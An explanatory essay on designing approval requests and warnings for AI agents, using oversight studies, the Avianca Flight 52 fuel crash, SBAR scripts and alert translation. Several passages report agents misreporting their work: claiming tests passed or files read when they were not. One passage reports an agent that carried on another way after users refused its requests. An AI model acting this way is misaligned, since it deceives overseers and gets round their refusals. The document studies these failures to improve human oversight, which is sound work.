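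In this case the check matters more than the risk estimate. Searching the archive account costs about $3 of the engineer's time, which is worthwhile whether the risk is 2% or 60%. The estimate becomes important when checking is expensive. If the engineer could only find out by spending a day restoring old tapes, at a cost of $800, the check would be worthwhile at a 20% risk of losing $50,000 but not at a 1% risk. The estimate also helps an engineer with a dozen of these requests decide which to look at first. If the agent can get permission to search the archive account itself, it should search it before asking anyone else to check.

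Whoever does the search should record the result, so that the next estimate is based on 51 cases. If engineers check only the volumes that already look dangerous, the recorded rate will be too high for the rest. Checking a few randomly chosen volumes each month would show how far off the rate is.

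## Giving the evidence needed to approve or refuse

An engineer can understand every word of an approval prompt and still approve something harmful, because the harm may come from how the next step combines with earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

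Nothing in that request looks wrong. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The prompt already describes the step accurately, so clearer wording would not help. A reviewer can see the problem only if they know what the file contains and what the user ruled out at the start. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden address, is visible in the request itself.

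The storage agent could be in the same position. Suppose the engineer told it to "delete old volumes, but keep at least one copy of every customer backup". In the morning it finds two identical volumes, billing-archive and billing-copy, and deletes billing-copy as a duplicate. In the afternoon it asks to delete billing-archive because nobody has opened it for 14 months. Either deletion might have been fine on its own, but together they could leave no copy of the backup.

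### Four ways to show the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much of this background reviewers need. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests from an agent that handled email, cloud documents or purchasing, making 960 decisions overall. Half of the requests broke a limit the user had set.

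Each interface built on the one before:

- Short description: a conventional prompt with a brief account of the next action.
- Exact details: the same prompt plus the precise details of the action, such as the file and recipient.
- Full log: all of that plus the user's original instructions and every earlier event in time order.
- Consequence view: the same facts as the full log, arranged around what the action would bring about.

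| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Consequence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions overall | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 seconds | 23.4 seconds | 38.6 seconds | 33.2 seconds |
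| Workload (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The rate of unsafe approvals was 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description. The 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way, based on a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

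The benefit of arranging the evidence better is less certain. People with the consequence view approved unsafe requests at a rate 8.3 points lower than people with the full log, although both groups had the same facts. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the type of task, the gap was 7.9 points. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the arrangement may have made no difference. The interval for the gain in comprehension also includes zero. Only the reduction of about five seconds per decision has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly.

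A company whose prompts show only the next step should therefore start by adding the user's instructions and the relevant history. The layout is worth improving too, but the evidence that this helps is weaker.

People shown more evidence also refused slightly more legitimate requests. This would matter more at work, where few requests are unsafe. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and reviewers behave as they did in the study. For every 100 requests, switching from the short description to the consequence view would stop about 0.3 more unsafe actions, block about six more legitimate ones and add 28 minutes of reviewing. That is roughly 19 more legitimate requests refused for each additional unsafe action stopped. The extra refusals and reviewing time are well worth it when the unsafe action would destroy $50,000 worth of backups, but not when it would put a document in the wrong folder.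 Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe request may also become less careful, as in other cases of alert fatigue.

The consequence view did no better than the full log when the violation came from a dependency across several steps. People approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for these cases, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

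### How to write a consequence statement

The consequence view follows four principles, and the invoice request shows why each is useful.

The screen starts by quoting the user's limit, "summary totals only". A user who wrote this hours ago may not remember it exactly, and a paraphrase by the agent such as "share the invoice summary" would leave out the restriction to totals.

Next, the reviewer sees the exact action. The software takes the tool, file and recipient from the command the agent is about to run, not from the agent's description of it. If any of these details change after the reviewer has seen them, the software checks again. Otherwise, the agent could send the file to a recipient the reviewer didn't approve.

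The reviewer sees a statement directly above the buttons that the proposed action would send the auditor an attachment the agent built from raw invoice rows. The statement does not label this a violation. The reviewer has to compare the action with the user's limit and decide.

"Built from" is slightly unclear, because a file of summary totals is also built from raw rows. "report.csv contains individual invoice rows" would be clearer, but the software needs good evidence before it can make that stronger claim. It tracks which files the agent used to make other files and, to be safe, assumes that anything made from a sensitive file may still contain sensitive data, so it would also flag a harmless file of totals. In the invoice example, the log also records that the agent selected the raw rows, which is enough evidence for the stronger claim.

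Finally, every claim links to the log entries that support it, so that a reviewer who doubts the claim can check it. The interface also marks where evidence is missing. For the storage agent, it lists the archive account as "not searched".

All the consequence statements in the study were correct. An incorrect one could be worse than a long log, because reviewers might trust it and stop checking. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should include incorrect statements to see whether reviewers catch them.

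### Why the facts should come from a log

An agent's own description of what it has done so far would be simpler to provide, but it may leave out most of the agent's actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with automatic logs of their actions in 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made only four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in 11.

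A summary has to leave most things out, so that figure isn't alarming by itself. It is more worrying that some agents reported actions they hadn't taken. One reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported sending its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no such command. When agents departed from their original plans, their reports also tended to match the plan more closely than their actions did. A storage agent that planned to search three accounts but searched only two might therefore report searching all three.

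Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured false claims of this kind more directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked agents running on 12 AI models to review sets of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though seeing a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent gave a misleading final report, either claiming to have read everything or not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

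An AI model judged whether each report was misleading, so the percentage of misleading reports could be somewhat off. The number of unread files is more certain because the researchers counted them from the logs. If the storage agent reports that it "checked all backup locations", the engineer needs to see a list of those locations from the log.

Users have found such errors themselves. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' accounts of delegated tasks that went wrong and found that the agent had misreported its own actions in 10.3% of the accounts. One user discovered that an agent had never properly updated one of 15 files. The accounts are public complaints, so the figure does not show how often agents misreport ordinary work.

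A log can show that a command was sent without showing that it worked, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. A complete log is also far too long for a message, and choosing the right entries is hard. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors could pick out the decisions that a user should verify. In one example, an agent's cleanup risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. On 100 real coding sessions, the best of eight models scored only 0.52 out of 1 at identifying the decision that the user later objected to. Grouping the log entries by instruction, action and response slightly improved most models' scores.

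A company should not depend on a model alone to select the evidence. For deletions, it can use a fixed rule, such as always listing earlier deletions of the same data. That rule would include billing-copy whether or not a model selected it.

### When evidence makes people too confident

Links and logs help only if people use them to test a claim. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that browses the web, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, one participant believed an agent's account that it had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser contained only two.

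The second study compared ways of summarizing the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people noticed 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of requirements and assumptions. The two formats were used with different tasks, which may account for some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. Even a sensible plan can include a badly executed step, which tends to be hard to see in a flowchart.

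In the third study, the researchers combined the list with links to the evidence and compared this display with the agent's ordinary one. People who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the combined display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the combined display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With so few participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

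The researchers suspect that green check marks contributed to the false confidence. When the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface put a check mark beside it. Hossain and colleagues' consequence view had no check marks or verdicts, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with it than with the full log. The studies differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence. Still, a green check mark beside "Backups checked" would be a bad idea in the storage agent's message. It would be better to write "Searched the production account, not the archive account", which shows the engineer what the agent covered.

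People may also check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. An engineer could make the same mistake by opening billing-archive, seeing that the files look old, and concluding that nobody needs them. The message should therefore name the check that could prove the deletion unsafe, which is a search of the archive account.

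### True facts that play down a risk

An explanation can cite accurate evidence and still mislead. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studied AI-written explanations of why a message might be a scam. One message said that the reader's bank account was suspended and asked for updated account details. A faithful explanation pointed out that urgent threats and requests for information are common in scams. A misleading one mentioned the same suspension and request but presented them as routine bank security.

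The researchers had 28 people make 252 ratings of such explanations on five-point scales. Among explanations that used evidence from a scam detector, faithful versions averaged 4.27 for helpfulness and misleading ones 3.00. The averages for how well the explanation drew on the message's contents were closer, at 3.89 and 3.66, and that difference could be due to chance. So readers partly noticed that something was wrong, but the misleading explanations still seemed well supported.

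The researchers instructed the AI model to play down the risk, so the results don't show how often this happens by accident. Participants only rated the explanations and never had to decide whether to trust a message.

The storage agent could write something similar: "Nobody has opened billing-archive for 14 months, and the agent has already deleted 30 other unused volumes." Both claims could be true and link to the log. But people rarely open a backup until something goes wrong, so 14 months without use isn't evidence that the company doesn't need it. A company that checked only whether each claim had a source would let this message through. It would do better to require the agent to state in every deletion request what the deletion could destroy, even when the agent rates the risk as small.

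### Whether anyone can undo the action

The request should also state whether the action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23% said they would never allow deletion. Practitioners also considered whether they could reverse a mistake. One interviewee was wary of deletion requests and relied on backups and saved versions of the code for protection.

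The researchers recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be reversed. This rests mainly on the interviews, since the survey percentages concern deletion in general. But the recommendation fits the earlier arithmetic, in which an easy way to recover deleted volumes greatly reduced the need to interrupt anyone.

"You can undo this" is a stronger promise than it seems. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes, which might look like this for a storage team:

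| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact restoration | Changing a volume's name back |
| Compensation | Sending a correction after emailing customers by mistake |
| Difficult recovery | Rebuilding lost data from old tapes |
| Irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a backup |

A system can honestly promise to restore data only if it has the earlier data, the authority to put it back and a recovery method that somebody has verified. Restoring the data must also preserve any work done since, and the promise must exclude effects outside the system's control. A 30-day recycle bin would not justify the promise if the engineer had no permission to restore from it, or if restoring a volume overwrote a week of new files.

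Partial undo also needs a label. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that previews which steps it would reverse and marks the effects it cannot reverse. If an agent has renamed 12 volumes and permanently deleted another, the button should say "Restore the 12 names" rather than "Undo all", which would be false, and the screen should add that the deleted volume will stay deleted.

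A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee in the practitioner study turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the agent was still respecting the refusals. The researchers recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For the storage agent, "Keep billing-archive" should also rule out emptying the volume or setting it to expire next week.

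### The complete message

The practitioner survey is also a reminder that many people will not read the whole request. Only 48% said they read permission requests carefully, while 34% said they skim them. The action and its consequence should therefore come near the top, with the supporting evidence below. The storage agent's full request could read as follows, from top to bottom:

| Text of the message | Function |
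|---|---|
| Storage cleanup agent (production account): | Identifies the sender and the system |
| Permanently delete the volume billing-archive? | Names the exact action and asks for a decision |
| This could destroy the last copy of the customers' backups. | States the combined consequence |
| Your instruction was: "Delete old volumes, but keep at least one copy of every customer backup." | Quotes the user's limit |
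| The agent deleted the duplicate volume, billing-copy, at 10:14 a.m. (log entry 31). | Gives the earlier step that makes this one dangerous |
| It found no other copy in the production account (log entry 47) and cannot search the archive account. | Gives the evidence and the gap in it |
| The risk is about 20%, because 10 of 50 similar volumes had no other copy. | Gives the probability and its basis |
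| To check, search the archive account for "billing", which takes about two minutes. | Names the check that would settle the question |
| Nobody can restore the volume after deletion. | Says whether the action is reversible |
| If you are unsure, keep it. The agent will not delete or empty it without your approval and is continuing with the other volumes. | Gives the safer choice and shows that there is no deadline |
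| "Delete billing-archive" and "Keep billing-archive" | Repeats the action on each button |

The message takes about half a minute to read. It omits the 14 months without use because mentioning them would lengthen the message and make deletion seem safer than it is.

Software can fill in almost all of this without the agent. The instruction, the command and the earlier deletion are in the log, the risk comes from past cases, and the storage system's settings determine whether anyone can restore the volume. The agent only has to add the suggested search, and a company that often handles backups could turn that into a standard line too.

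An approval should cover only what the engineer saw. If someone saves new files to billing-archive after the message goes out, the software should cancel any approval and send an updated request.

Most requests need much less than this. The agent can delete an empty test volume without asking, and record the deletion, if the company can restore the volume for 30 days and no rule requires approval. If a rule does require approval, the request only needs to give the sender, the action and the recovery period: "Storage cleanup agent (test account): Delete the empty volume test-7? You can restore it until 30 June."

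## Making warnings work across languages and ranks

An accurate warning can still make a situation seem less serious than it is. When the sender and receiver have different first languages, a phrase that sounds urgent to one can sound routine to the other. A junior person may also soften a warning to someone more senior. Language clearly contributed to the crash of a Colombian airliner in 1990, and rank may have too.

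### Avianca Flight 52

On 25 January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 ran out of fuel near New York, and 73 of the 158 people on board died. The crew had told controllers that fuel was low and thought they were getting special treatment. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out the radio calls in its accident report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991).

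The Boeing 707 had left Medellín with enough fuel for the trip plus a reserve, but bad weather and heavy traffic kept it circling in three places for 77 minutes in total. Only the first officer, the captain's deputy, spoke to the controllers.

- 8:44 p.m. A controller tells the crew to expect to wait until 9:05. The first officer replies, "I think we need priority". He says they can wait about five more minutes, and then that they can no longer reach Boston, their backup airport, because "we run out of fuel now".
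- 8:46. A second controller phones the next control unit and says that the plane can wait only five more minutes. He has not heard the remark about running out of fuel.
- 8:54. The next unit, unaware of any fuel problem, has the plane fly a full circle to make room for other traffic.
- 9:09. One of the crew says in Spanish that the controllers are giving them priority.
- 9:23. The captain abandons the landing because he cannot see the runway.
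- 9:24. The captain says, "tell them we are in emergency." The first officer tells the tower that they will try again and that "we're running out of fuel". The tower answers, "okay." When the captain asks whether he has told them, the first officer says yes.
- 9:26. A controller plans to take the plane about 15 miles out before turning it back, and asks whether that is fine for its fuel. The first officer says, "I guess so, thank you very much."
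- 9:32. Two engines stop, and the first officer asks for "priority, please". The plane crashes about a minute later.

Controllers told the NTSB that they would respond immediately to "mayday", "pan, pan, pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" did not require any specific response. The crew had reason to think otherwise, because Boeing's bulletins told pilots to request "priority" when fuel was very low. An Avianca captain also testified that the airline's Boeing-trained instructors believed "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers. Avianca did not teach its crews specific words for this situation, according to *New Disclosure in Inquiry On Avianca Plane Crash* (1990). The controllers responded to "priority" by quickly letting the plane leave its holding pattern, so both sides thought they had dealt with the request.

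"Running out of fuel" was no clearer, because every aircraft in flight is using up its fuel and the first officer never said how many minutes were left. He used nearly the same words at 8:46, when the engines had about 46 minutes left to run, and at 9:24, when the first engine was about eight minutes from stopping.

The first officer spoke English well enough for controllers to understand him, according to the NTSB. The investigators thought the captain's English was probably too limited for him to notice that the first officer had not passed on the word "emergency". Rank might help explain why the first officer answered "I guess so", since he was 28 and had moved to the Boeing 707 only three months earlier. But the NTSB did not list deference as a cause, and nobody from the cockpit survived to explain the answer.

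Using the right word at 8:46 would probably have saved the flight, but it might not have by 9:24, when the NTSB thought the crash may already have been inevitable. The crew also spoke up too late, after they had used the fuel they needed to reach Boston.

The NTSB majority named the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Christopher Hart dissented on this point because "mayday" and "emergency" already existed and would have worked. Hart was right about the last ten minutes, but earlier in the evening a crew in this position also needs a way to say that there is no emergency yet but another delay would cause one. American publications and Avianca's own manual already had the term "minimum fuel" for this, but the crew did not use it.

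### "Minimum fuel" and "mayday fuel"

"Minimum fuel" meant different things in different parts of the world until the International Civil Aviation Organization standardized it in November 2012, according to IFALPA's *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* (2012). The rules depend on the final reserve, fuel that a flight should still have when it lands. For a jet this is normally enough for 30 minutes. Britain's aviation regulator sets out the steps in Civil Aviation Authority's *Protecting Final Reserve Fuel and The Minimum Fuel Declaration* (2023):

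| Situation | What the pilot says | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected delay may use up the fuel for reaching another airport | Asks how long the delay will be, in any words | Gives the expected delay |
| The flight is committed to one airport, and any change may mean landing with less than the final reserve | "Minimum fuel" | Gives the delay or the distance left to fly, but does not have to give priority |
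| The flight will land with less than the final reserve even at the nearest safe airport | "Mayday, mayday, mayday, fuel" | Handles the flight as an emergency |

Suppose a jet is committed to one airport and expects to land with 33 minutes of fuel. A five-minute delay would reduce this to 28, so the pilot says "minimum fuel". If the controller then reports a 10-minute delay, the pilot expects to land with 23 minutes of fuel and declares "mayday fuel".

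By this rule, Avianca's pilots should have declared an emergency much earlier. At 8:46 they had about 46 minutes of fuel, so they had to land within 16 minutes to keep the reserve. Their first attempt to land came 37 minutes later. (These figures are rough, because the abandoned landing used extra fuel.)

Fixed phrases are easy to recognize in any accent, and each has a definite response. They also leave the pilot less to judge. Pilots who declare an emergency may have to write a report afterwards, which gives them a reason to delay, but the rule requires them to declare one once the predicted fuel falls below a set amount. A fixed phrase is also easier to pass to the next controller than a vague remark. EASA's *In-Flight Fuel Management* (2018), a bulletin from the European regulator, notes that controllers should now tell the next unit about a flight's fuel state when they hand the flight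 over. Avianca's remarks about fuel got lost at two such handovers. At one of them, the tower did not pass on the remark made at 9:24.

A fixed phrase works only if both people know its definition. EASA reported in 2018 that pilots and controllers frequently misunderstood and misused "minimum fuel", and the Civil Aviation Authority described the same problem in 2023. Both relied on incident reports, which can't show how often people use the phrase correctly. Part of the trouble may be that "minimum fuel" sounds like a request for help, when it is only a statement of fact. Its ordinary words may also add to the confusion, whereas "Mayday" has no everyday meaning.

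### How pilots correct each other

Most problems in a cockpit have no standard phrase, so pilots must choose their own words. In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave 157 American airline pilots eight descriptions of incidents in which the other pilot had made a mistake, such as flying toward a storm. The participants wrote exactly what they would say, and the researchers sorted the requests into six types. The last column of the table adapts each type to a storage agent's request that an engineer postpone an automatic erasure.

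| Type of request | Pilot's words | Storage agent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Postpone tonight's erasure." |
| Shared obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "We need to postpone tonight's erasure." |
| Suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's postpone tonight's erasure." |
| Question | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "When would you like the erasure to run?" |
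| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to postpone the erasure." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "That volume looks important." |

(A "return" is an echo on the weather radar.)

Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly gave hints, but both became more direct as the danger rose. Commands made up 47% of captains' requests in low-risk incidents and 63% in high-risk ones. Fischer reports in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* that the combined share of commands, obligations and suggestions among first officers rose from 24% to 47%, though hints were still their most common choice. In the dangerous incidents, first officers were also less direct about a captain's embarrassing blunder than about a small oversight. This is worrying because a clear warning matters most when someone makes a serious mistake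 in a dangerous situation.

Rank had a similar but weaker effect among another 376 pilots from three European countries. Among American pilots, rank mattered more than gender.

Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots to rate how well each type of request would get them to act. Captains rated requests as if they came from first officers, and first officers rated them as if they came from captains. Both groups preferred statements of shared obligation to commands, even when the risk was high. They also gave higher ratings to requests that came with a reason, and found them just as direct as requests without one. So a first officer could say, "There's a storm 25 miles ahead. We need to turn right now."

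Captains also rated first officers' hints above their commands, but politeness counted toward the score, because the researchers defined an effective request as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate". The captains had also just read a description of the problem, which made the hints easy to understand. A busy captain who hasn't noticed the storm might take "looks mean" as small talk. Fischer warns that listeners can miss the point of a hint or mistake its politeness for indecision. In recordings of real crews, captains were less likely to accept suggestions that their juniors had softened, which supports this concern.

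### Scripts for speaking up

Some people notice a risk and say nothing. *Speaking Up About Patient Safety, Withholding Voice and Safety Climate* surveyed healthcare trainees in Colombia, Mexico and Spain, 771 of whom had worked in clinical settings. In the previous month, 88% had been worried about a patient's safety, and more than a third had stayed silent in a risky situation.

Hospitals try to prevent this with scripts. The best known, SBAR, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning a doctor might say:

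- Situation: "Mr. Lee's oxygen level has dropped to 86%."
- Background: "He had hip surgery yesterday."
- Assessment: "I think he may have a blood clot in his lung."
- Recommendation: "I need you to see him now."

A nurse who stops after the first line has only hinted. The script requires the nurse to give an opinion and make a request, the two parts a junior person is most likely to leave out.

Another script is for someone whose first warning had no effect. The speaker says "I'm concerned", then "I'm uncomfortable" and finally "This is a safety issue", giving the reason each time. As with "minimum fuel", the listener must know the script, or they may hear "uncomfortable" as a remark about the speaker's feelings.

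It is less clear whether these scripts help patients. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies that measured 26 patient outcomes. Eight improved significantly, six did not change significantly, and 11 reportedly improved, but without a test of whether chance could explain the change. Chance alone would produce about one significant improvement in 26, so eight is encouraging. But many SBAR studies only compare a hospital before and after it introduced the script, and other things may also have changed. Müller and colleagues called the evidence moderate, and strongest for phone calls. More recent reviewers rated its certainty as low.

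The results may be mixed partly because staff don't always follow the SBAR script. Of four classroom studies that checked how closely people followed it, three found large improvements after training. Five studies in working hospitals found only small or moderate improvements.

Training people to speak up seems to change what they do more than how they feel. *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up* (2023), on the US government patient-safety site PSNet, summarizes a review of 11 studies. The training made nurses more likely to speak up about errors but did not significantly change their attitudes or confidence. Nurses may therefore not need to feel brave to use a script. But an earlier review, also summarized by PSNet, found no studies that had measured how such training directly affected patients' health.

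The senior person needs training too. In a 2009 crash, a first officer did not press the captain about continuing to land with uneven wing flaps. Investigators asked for exercises that teach first officers to voice concerns firmly and captains to welcome them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit.

### Translating a warning

Scripts and standard phrases can't help members of the public who have never learned them, and some of those people don't read the main language well. The US National Weather Service sends phone alerts in English and Spanish and is testing automated translation, with more languages planned, according to Daily Press' *Emergency agencies expand options for getting info to the public* (2026). An immigrant-rights group in Michigan told the newspaper that some residents still risk missing crucial information.

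A careful human translation can still lose the urgency of the original. The Weather Service has long translated "warning" as *aviso* and the less serious "advisory" as *advertencia*. But in everyday Spanish, *advertencia* means a warning and *aviso* often means just a notice, so readers could think the advisory is more serious than the warning. As with evacuation orders, a plain instruction such as "Move to higher ground now" avoids the problem.

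Machine translation is faster but can introduce dangerous errors. In 2019, Elaine Khoong and colleagues tested Google Translate on instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. It translated 92% of the sentences correctly into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones had errors that could have caused significant harm. Translation software has improved a lot since then, so these rates are probably out of date, but the difference between the languages is still a reason to test each one separately.

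An automated service can also stop. In April 2025 the Weather Service paused its translations for several weeks because a contract had lapsed. In January of that year, the FCC had approved ready-made phone alerts in 13 languages besides English. Phones would store the translations and display the one that matched the owner's settings. People can check ready-made messages in advance, but such messages suit only foreseen dangers.

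A company whose engineers speak different languages can combine the two methods. People translate the fixed sentences and button labels once, software inserts the volume's name and the deadline unchanged, and a machine translates only the rest. The English original should stay visible so engineers can check anything that looks odd.

Simple English makes translation safer and also helps engineers who read the original as a second language. "Hold off on the purge until we've run this down" contains two idioms, which "Do not delete billing-archive. Wait for Maria's answer" avoids. Ambiguous words are also a risk. Chinese has different words for the "volume" of a disk and the "volume" of a loudspeaker, so translation software can pick the wrong one. "The agent may not delete billing-archive" could mean that the agent lacks permission or that it might decide not to, so it is clearer to write "The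 agent does not have permission to delete billing-archive."

### Softened reports from AI agents

An AI agent is in a position much like a first officer's. It often notices a problem first, but someone else has the authority to act. Suppose the storage agent has deleted the duplicate volume, billing-copy, as before, and now discovers that billing-archive is damaged. In this case the company's system keeps deleted volumes until 6 p.m., but the agent can't restore them itself. A softened report could read:

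> The cleanup is going well, with 31 volumes removed so far. One small thing: billing-archive seems a bit off, so it might be worth a look when you get a chance.

Everything in this report could be true, apart perhaps from "small". But it starts with good news, leaves out the agent's own part in the problem, and gives no deadline. "A bit off" and "worth a look" are also hard on a second-language reader. A direct version could read:

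> We need to restore billing-copy before 6:00 p.m. today, or the company may lose its customers' backups. The agent deleted billing-copy at 10:14 a.m. as a duplicate of billing-archive, but billing-archive is damaged and does not open. The agent does not have permission to restore billing-copy.

The direct version states a shared obligation and gives a reason, which is the form pilots rated highest. It is not rude, and the agent does not need to apologize at length. The message covers all four parts of SBAR and puts the recommendation first in case the engineer reads only one line.

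The pilots were rating colleagues who would share the consequences of a mistake, so engineers may react differently to "we" from a program. A reasonable alternative without "we" would be "Restore billing-copy before 6:00 p.m. today." The research on pilots also doesn't show how often AI agents soften bad news. Smyth and colleagues' experiment, in which agents glossed over files they had not read, comes closer, but those agents were reporting on routine reviews, not escalating an emergency.

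A company could also give its agents two standard phrases, modeled on the ones for fuel. Suppose engineers usually answer within 40 minutes and restoring a volume takes 20, so the agent needs a reserve of 60 minutes. If more than 60 minutes remain before a possible loss, its message would begin "Data at risk". If less time remains, as it would after 5 p.m. in this example, the message would begin "Data emergency". Translators would have to translate each phrase only once.

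Software should choose the phrase based on the deadline, rather than letting the agent choose. A pilot who says "mayday" may have to explain why, but an agent has no such reason to hold back, and engineers would soon ignore "Data emergency" if the agent used it too freely. Any program or person that forwards the message should keep the phrase and the deadline unchanged. Otherwise an engineer who has to tell a director about the lost backups might turn "Data emergency" back into "a small issue with the cleanup".

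## Confirming receipt, setting time limits and cancelling alerts

An engineer in a meeting presses "Acknowledge" to stop a phone from buzzing, and may have read only the first line of the storage agent's warning, or none of it. The company's system still records that someone has received the warning and stops trying to reach anyone else. Senders have better ways to check whether a message got through, but each has its own weakness.

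| Confirmation | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Someone responded to the signal | Whether they read or understood the message |
| Read-back | They took in the details they repeated | Whether they understand the consequences and will act |
| Observed action | The right thing has happened | Nothing about the result, but a mistake may show up too late to prevent |

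Air traffic control relies on read-back, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026), which grades these mistakes by how much harm they could do, describes a pilot who is told to descend to 4,000 feet and reads back 5,000. Another pilot repeats "turn left" but leaves out the heading, so the controller can't be sure where the aircraft will go. If either pilot had answered only "understood", the controller would have had no sign of a problem.

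Someone still has to notice an error in a read-back. *SCOPE* (2026) tests software for checking read-backs. In one example, a pilot repeated heading 330 as "30" and one automated checker accepted it. The same checker rejected a correct read-back whose wording differed slightly from the controller's. A large language model judged both cases correctly, but two examples can't show how reliable it is.

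Long messages are harder to repeat. *ATCion* (2026), a study of visual aids for pilots, measured read-back accuracy under three conditions. In the condition with the lowest scores, accuracy averaged 85% for messages of up to four terms but 49% for longer ones. In the other two conditions, it was about 78% for the longer messages. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but a sender who wants a reliable read-back should probably ask for one or two critical details instead of the whole message.

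Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) explain in *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* that hospitals borrowed read-back from aviation. Laboratory staff who phone a nurse or doctor with a dangerous test result ask them to repeat it. During one month at a South African hospital, this exposed errors in 51 of 472 calls (10.8%). Nearly two-thirds of the errors were in the patient's folder number and only 6% were in the name. Similarly, an engineer is more likely to garble an ID like "vol-0a83f7" than a name like "billing-archive".

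Use of read-back varies a lot. An older survey of 121 institutions, summarized in CAP Today's *Study findings in brief*, found read-back in 96% of calls about critical results. *Critical values notification* reports that in Nigeria in 2015, only nine of the 38 laboratories that phoned results required it. The 92 surgical staff surveyed for *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* mostly agreed that read-back reduces errors, but saw finding time for it as a significant barrier.

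A correct read-back shows only what the receiver intends to do. A pilot can repeat "4,000 feet" and then dial in 5,000, so some controllers' screens also show the altitude the crew has selected. Senders also need to check that their own messages went out. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, a state audit found that people in four evacuation zones had received no phone alert for an evacuation order. CBS News' *California audit finds gaps in emergency alerts during Eaton and Palisades fires* reports that the auditor recommended the state confirm through a second source that local agencies have sent their alerts.

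For the storage agent, the roles reverse once the engineer replies. If the engineer types "keep it until Maria has looked", the agent is now the one receiving an instruction, so it should do the read-back:

> The agent will keep billing-archive until Maria confirms that another copy exists. It will continue deleting the other volumes on the list. Is that right?

The last part might surprise an engineer who meant to stop the whole cleanup. The company should also check the agent's actions afterwards, because a language model can restate an instruction correctly and then not follow it.

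### Why people check before they act

People who understand a warning often still look for a second opinion. They phone a relative, search for news or check whether the neighbors are leaving. Researchers who study warnings call this milling. It uses up time that people may need to escape, but it also lets them catch mistakes.

On 29 November 2026, after a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Alaska's western Aleutian Islands, people in the town of Unalaska received phone alerts telling them to move to high ground, but the town's sirens did not sound. KUCB's *Why Unalaska phones got a tsunami alert* (2026) explains that the sirens were correctly silent because the tsunami warning covered only communities farther west. The phone system can't target areas that small, so it alerted everyone in a much larger census area. The city checked with the tsunami center and the state, then told subscribers to its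 text messages that Unalaska was outside the warning.

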